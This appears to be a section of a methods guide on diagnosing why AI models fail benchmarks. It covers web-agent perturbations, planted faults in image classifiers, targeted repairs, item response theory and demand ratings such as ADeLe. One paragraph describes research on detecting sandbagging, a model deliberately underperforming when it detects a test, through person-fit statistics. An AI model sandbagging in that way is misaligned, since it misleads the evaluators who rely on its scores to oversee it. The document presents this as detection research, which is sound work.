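Human participants passed every milestone in every setting, in about eight steps on average, so the altered tasks were all solvable. Every model did worse under every perturbation than without one. But the agents passed only about half the milestones on unaltered pages, so many tasks had already gone wrong before a perturbation could affect them.

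The two double-click settings differ only in whether the page explains the rule. The explanation raised the average score by five points, but the agents still scored about 23 points below their unperturbed result, so most of the loss can't come from failing to discover the rule. The explanation raised the scores of Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by about ten points each, but barely changed GLM-4.6V's.

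The double-click rule probably tests perception and memory as well as action selection. When a single click only highlights a button, an agent sees much the same thing as when a click fails at random, so it has to notice that nothing happened and work out why. The agents also came close to the 100-step limit in both double-click settings, so they may have missed some milestones because they ran out of steps. Running the same tasks with a higher limit would distinguish slow agents from those that never adapt. It would also allow a fairer comparison with the cluttered pages, where the agents used hardly any extra steps.

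WAREX, a 2025 reliability test for web agents, adds network and page faults to benchmarks that developers already use. These faults are hard to assign to one stage, because a half-loaded page disrupts both what the agent sees and what its next click does. According to Bai and colleagues, WAREX also found that agents' results varied substantially when they repeated the same task under identical settings. In StressWeb, cluttered code lowered scores by an average of four points on 149 tasks. For any single model, a loss of that size could easily be run-to-run variation, but the average loss is more credible because all eight models' scores fell.

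## How can a diagnosis be checked?

Bai and colleagues aimed each of their website perturbations at one stage of an agent's work, but they had no independent record of which stage had failed. Most diagnostic tests lack such a record. Testers can instead plant a fault in a model to see whether the test detects it, repair the supposed weakness to see which scores change, or use the diagnosis to predict results they haven't yet seen.

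### Planting a fault

The shop's testers could retrain a copy of Model C on orders in which delivery always costs 4 dollars. The copy would probably learn to add 4 whatever charge the record lists. A good test should then show a new drop in score when the testers change the delivery charge, and no new drop on the other axes. Since any retraining can shift scores, the testers should retrain another copy on ordinary orders for comparison.

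Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, planted two faults in a small image classifier. The images came from dSprites, a computer-generated collection of squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The classifier had to name the shape. In its 30,000 training images, squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, so it could answer from position alone. The images also showed only five of the 40 possible orientations. The classifier scored 100% on these images and 49.9% on a balanced test set.

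Sarkar then ran a separate ANOVA for each feature on the classifier's loss, its error score for each image, using 5,000 balanced images. After Holm's correction, all five features were significant:

| Feature | *F* | Share of variation in loss | Planted fault | Sarkar's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 219.7 | 8.1% | none | none (it is the answer) |
| Orientation | 45.9 | 26.5% | missing levels | missing levels |
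| Scale | 5.8 | 0.6% | none | none |
| Horizontal position | 2.1 | 1.3% | shortcut | shortcut |
| Vertical position | 1.5 | 0.9% | none | none |

(The shares follow from *F*, the number of levels and the number of images.)

The audit clearly found the missing orientations, but the evidence that it found the position shortcut is much weaker. Under the paper's rule, a feature that shouldn't matter but has a significant effect counts as a shortcut unless the model does badly on levels that were rare or absent in training. Scale and vertical position both had significant effects and were well covered in training, so they should also have counted as shortcuts. Someone who didn't know where the faults were would have had little reason to pick horizontal position over the other two.

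Scale may matter simply because small shapes are harder to recognise. Auditing a classifier trained on balanced images would have shown how much of each effect comes from ordinary difficulty, but the paper doesn't include this check.

The position shortcut barely registered because it is an interaction, and Sarkar's ANOVA measured only main effects. Suppose a classifier went entirely by position:

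| | On the left | In the middle | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | right | wrong | wrong |
| Ellipse | wrong | right | wrong |
| Heart | wrong | wrong | right |

A classifier that relied completely on position would be right a third of the time at every position, so position would have no main effect on accuracy even though it decided every answer. The whole dependence would appear in the shape-by-position interaction. Sarkar acknowledges that settings with strong interactions may need a fuller ANOVA, but the first planted fault was already such a setting. This also weakens the claim that later training removed the shortcut, which rests on *F* for horizontal position falling from 2.1 to 1.0, because this classifier could also have an *F* of about 1.

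A test on artificial scenes gives better evidence for the audit. A model had to label every pixel in pictures of three objects. All 500 training scenes had the same lighting direction, brightness, plain background and camera angle, and no object hid another. Only the objects' material varied. On 400 balanced scenes, four of the five features fixed in training had statistically significant effects, with the background's the largest (*F* = 89.8), and material did not. The fifth feature, camera angle, had an *F* of 2.2, though the new angles may have done little harm at that stage.

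Sarkar called the background fault a shortcut, but that label is questionable. The model had not been trained on complicated backgrounds, which fits the paper's definition of a gap in coverage. The label matters because the paper prescribes different repairs for shortcuts and gaps in coverage.

Sarkar also planted a fault in the test. In one image generator, changing the drawing style also changed an object's size, so the style axis no longer had selective influence. Compared with a clean generator, *F* rose by 4.7 for style and fell by 7.9 for size, as expected if some of the effect of size had leaked into style. But *F* also fell by 4.1 for shape, although nothing had leaked into or out of shape. Testers can detect such a leak more directly by measuring the objects in the pictures.

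### The eight-image plan

Sarkar presents the method as a way to use fewer images. The full set of dSprites combinations has 737,280 images, while the paper's fractional factorial plan covers two levels of each of the five features in eight runs. The paper calls this a resolution IV design, which would separate main effects from two-way interactions. But the plan sets the fourth feature's column equal to the product of the first two, which mixes that feature's main effect with their interaction, so the design has resolution III.

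This error could have changed the diagnosis. If the letters in the plan follow the order in which the paper lists the features, the shape-by-position interaction is aliased with the main effect of scale, so testers who ran the eight images would have mistaken the planted shortcut for a problem with scale.

The published audits used 5,000 and 400 balanced images instead of the eight-image plan, because Sarkar wanted greater statistical power. They therefore don't show that eight images would have been enough to find either fault, or that the method saves anything.

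### Repairing the weakness

A repair is most informative when the testers write down beforehand what each diagnosis predicts. For items with long records and four-step totals, the direct tests suggested most of Model C's failures came from calculation. If so, training that made its copying perfect should raise success only from 40% to about 44%, its rate when given the right entries. A search step that always gives the model only order 1042 should raise success to about 80%, the rate with short records. A large gain from the copying training would mean the testers had misunderstood the failure.

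Sarkar repaired the shape classifier with 3,000 extra images. Some showed the missing orientations, and others came in pairs that differed only in horizontal position. For comparison, Sarkar gave other copies the same number of images drawn without any diagnosis:

| Extra training | Accuracy on balanced test images |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Targeted images, with a penalty for reacting to position | 75.1% |
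| Targeted images | 79.0% |
| Random balanced images | 82.4% |
| Domain randomization | 85.1% |

Domain randomization means varying irrelevant features widely so that a model learns to ignore them. The paper treats the last two rows as an "oracle" because those images came from the full balanced collection. But anyone who can generate a shape at a chosen position and orientation can also generate one at random, so in this experiment a developer would have done better to skip the diagnosis and use domain randomization.

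Random images did better partly because they had so few features to cover. If a model had fifty features and only two faults, most random images would cover things it could already do, and targeting might work better. Sarkar's results neither support nor rule this out. In the pixel-labelling task, targeted images raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.948 to 0.9995 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random images raised it to 1.000. Both scores are too close to the maximum to show which approach is better.

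The gain from 49.9% to 79.0% is also weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it looks, because almost any varied images would have helped this classifier. A better control would be 3,000 images that varied only vertical position. If those barely helped, the testers could credit the gain to the features they had targeted. To learn how much each of the two repairs contributed, they would also need to make them separately as well as together, as in a factorial design. The robot model that Fei and colleagues retrained provides stronger evidence in this respect, because its camera score rose far more than its score on starting positions, which the new data didn't vary.

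### When one repair seems to cause another fault

Testers should rerun every axis after a repair, including those that were fine before. In the pixel-labelling task, Sarkar added a penalty whenever the model's internal response differed between two scenes that were identical except for a targeted feature. The dependence on those features fell, but other dependences rose:

| Feature | *F* before | *F* after |
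|---|---|---|
| Background | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Lighting direction | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Brightness | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |

Sarkar calls this "sensitivity transfer" and suggests that suppressing one cue frees capacity in the network, which then becomes sensitive to other cues. In the shape classifier, *F* for scale similarly rose from 5.8 to 26.3.

The increases in *F* don't prove that the model became worse at handling new camera angles. *F* compares the variation linked to a factor with the remaining variation, so it can rise sharply when a repair removes most other errors and leaves a small one behind. That seems likely here, because the overlap score had risen to 0.998. Even if the whole shortfall came from one of the three camera angles, the score at that angle would be about 0.994, still well above the earlier overall average of 0.948. Camera angle accounted for about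 40% of the variation in loss after the repair, up from 1% before, but there was probably much less loss by then.

Testers could settle this by comparing the average loss at each camera angle before and after the repair, and by auditing a model trained on the same targeted images without the penalty. If *F* for camera angle also rose in that model, the penalty could not be the reason. The published audits cover only the model trained with the penalty.

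### Inferring abilities from existing answers

A diagnosis that fits old results may fail to predict new ones, so prediction is a stricter check. Some researchers try to predict new results without altering any test items, by inferring a model's abilities from the pattern of its existing answers.

Their main tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human tests. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

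P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73% for an item with *a* = 1 and 88% for one with *a* = 2. Software estimates all these quantities together from a table of which test-takers got which items right. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. Others allow for lucky guesses or give each test-taker several abilities.

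Model C shows why a good statistical fit doesn't reveal how a model works. Its four success rates for length and steps fit the Rasch model perfectly, with a single ability, because the two effects add in log-odds. Yet in the direct tests, two separate steps explained the same four rates. A developer could use the Rasch model to predict further answers well, but not to find which step to repair.

When a task involves several abilities, researchers also need a rule for how those abilities combine, as the shop's testers did. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give the example of recognising a person by face or voice, where either ability can make up for the lack of the other.

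The estimated difficulties and abilities also depend on which models were tested, so adding a new generation of models can change them all. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often do not match the conditions of human testing, for which the standard methods were designed. A school exam might have thousands of pupils and fifty questions, while a benchmark often has thousands of questions and far fewer models.

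Item response theory can still help testers spot odd results. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. One concern was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it detects a test. To look for it, they used person-fit statistics, which measure how unlikely a model's answers are given its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones would stand out.

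### Two abilities behind sixteen benchmarks

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, applies a version of item response theory that models several abilities to 100 language models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Ai2 didn't label the benchmarks by subject. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

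BBQ, a benchmark commonly grouped with safety tests, checks whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what as well as avoid assumptions about age. Across the 100 models, BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. A low score may therefore reflect weak reasoning more than reliance on stereotypes.

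BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers the researchers had held back, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumed a model does as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. The simpler method is a weak baseline because it ignores the difficulty of individual questions. A version of BenchMIRT with one ability per model would also account for difficulty, so the nine-point gain doesn't show that separating safety from reasoning improved the predictions. The test also didn't cover new tasks, since BenchMIRT had already been fitted to other models' answers to the same questions.

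The two dimensions also depend on Ai2's choice of six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix could produce different dimensions. The plain average ranked models on held-out questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Six scores that behave like two

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, asked how many separate things a set of scores measures. They start by finding independent patterns in how models' results differ. If *λ*ᵢ is the share of the variation that pattern *i* explains, their "effective dimensionality" is

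1 / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + ...).

The effective number of patterns in six benchmark scores equals 1 when a single pattern explains all the variation and 6 when six patterns explain equal shares. For the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, across 4,576 models, it is about 1.7, and the largest pattern alone explains 75.6% of the variation. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so an average of the six scores largely counts what these two measure twice.

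The number of categories a benchmark lists is evidently a poor guide to how many things it measures. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has 20 categories of tool use, but its effective dimensionality is 1.5. BigCodeBench, a programming test that lists no categories, has an effective dimensionality of 29, though Sha and Zhao found only eight or nine patterns in it that stood out from chance. They recommend using effective dimensionality to spot redundancy, not to count capabilities.

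Even as a sign of redundancy, the measure describes differences between models, which may be weak evidence about the processes inside any one of them. It also depends on which models are sampled. Large models tend to beat small ones at everything, so a sample with both will make unrelated abilities look like one. In the full sample, models that did well on MATH also tended to do well on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories (correlation about 0.5). In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64.

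Intervention avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself. Finding and calculating might have a correlation of 0.95 across models, but adding a search step to the shop's assistant could still fix finding without affecting calculating. A benchmark with many perturbation axes might also rank the models identically on every axis. The extra axes would then be of little use for choosing between models, as Lee and Kang suspected of some of their own measures.

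### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe, a method Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, avoids the dependence on other models by rating the questions directly. It uses 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and finding relevant information, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

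A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured, then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. Adding more hard questions would lower its average score but should leave its ability estimate much the same.

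To test the ratings, they trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor took a question's 18 ratings, plus a score for how hard the question is to guess, and estimated the chance that its model would succeed. They measured the predictors' accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The table shows averages across the models, with stronger models weighted more heavily.

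| Information used | New questions from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Predictions based on the ratings held up better than those based on the question text as the questions became less familiar, which suggests that the ratings capture something general. But on unseen benchmarks, asking GPT-4o a single question about difficulty was nearly as useful as all 19 ratings. The predictions are therefore good evidence that the ratings track difficulty, but much weaker evidence that a model has 18 separate abilities.

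The predictor also differs from the ability profile. A developer would read the profile as the diagnosis, but the predictor learns directly from a model's past successes and failures. When Zhou and colleagues instead predicted success with a formula that compares a model's abilities with a question's demands, the AUROC was at best 0.76 on the same collection of questions, only slightly above the 0.73 for general difficulty.

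Microsoft's summary for general readers, *ADeLe*, gives the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The research paper reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for new questions from familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 for unseen tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are correct.

The preprint describes the explanations as causal, which goes too far. Questions with high logic ratings also tend to have high ratings for abstraction and other demands, and nobody varied one demand while holding the rest fixed. Testers could do this by editing a question so that its logic rating rises by one level and its other ratings stay the same. If a model's ability in logic lies between the two levels, the model's success rate should fall from above 50% to below 50%. Without such edits, the ratings sort questions carefully but, like other ways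 of sorting them, can't isolate the effect of a single demand.

### When inference and intervention disagree

Interventions and ratings of task demands can each expose weaknesses in the other. An intervention is reliable only if the edit changes just what the testers intended, and ratings can help check that. RIMO, a mathematics benchmark, has one set of olympiad problems with numerical answers and another that requires proofs. The RIMO paper attributes models' lower scores on proofs to a deficit in reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues rated both sets, they found that the proofs required only moderately more reasoning, and that the demands on written expression increased more. The grading method also differed, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

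A diagnosis inferred from existing questions depends on those questions separating one ability from another, which testers can check by changing a question. For example, they could rewrite the BBQ question about the Uber to make it easy to tell who did what, while keeping the details that could prompt a stereotyped answer. If a model's score rose sharply, confusion was part of the problem, as BenchMIRT suggests. If the score stayed low and the model kept choosing the grandfather, prejudice would be the better explanation.

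Agreement is most convincing when the two approaches use different questions. Suppose Model C loses 30 points on long records and also has a low inferred ability on other benchmarks that require searching through text. A flaw in the shop's edit could explain the first result but hardly the second. If both results came from the same items, the agreement would be weaker evidence, since one misleading item could affect both. Even with different questions, agreement wouldn't settle whether finding or calculating had failed, because long texts might impair both steps on all the benchmarks.

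Two results can conflict and both be right. Model C could lose 30 points on long records and still have a high inferred ability, because item response theory compares it with other models, which may lose even more. The benchmarks might also contain few texts as long as a fifty-order record. If the inferred ability is low but the score doesn't drop, the testers' change may have been too mild, or the benchmark's search questions may be hard for some other reason, such as obscure vocabulary. Testers can distinguish these explanations by running several models on the edited items and by trying longer records.

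The testers can also combine the approaches in one analysis. The linear logistic test model, a version of item response theory from 1973, treats an item's difficulty as the sum of contributions from its features. If the shop ran its eight cells on twenty models, it could use the features that the testers varied on purpose to estimate how much difficulty a long record adds. It could then predict results for combinations that nobody had run. But the basic version assumes that each feature adds the same difficulty for every model, so it would not capture the difference between Model A, which does poorly on long records, and Model B, which does poorly on long calculations. To capture that difference, the testers would have to let each feature's effect vary by model.
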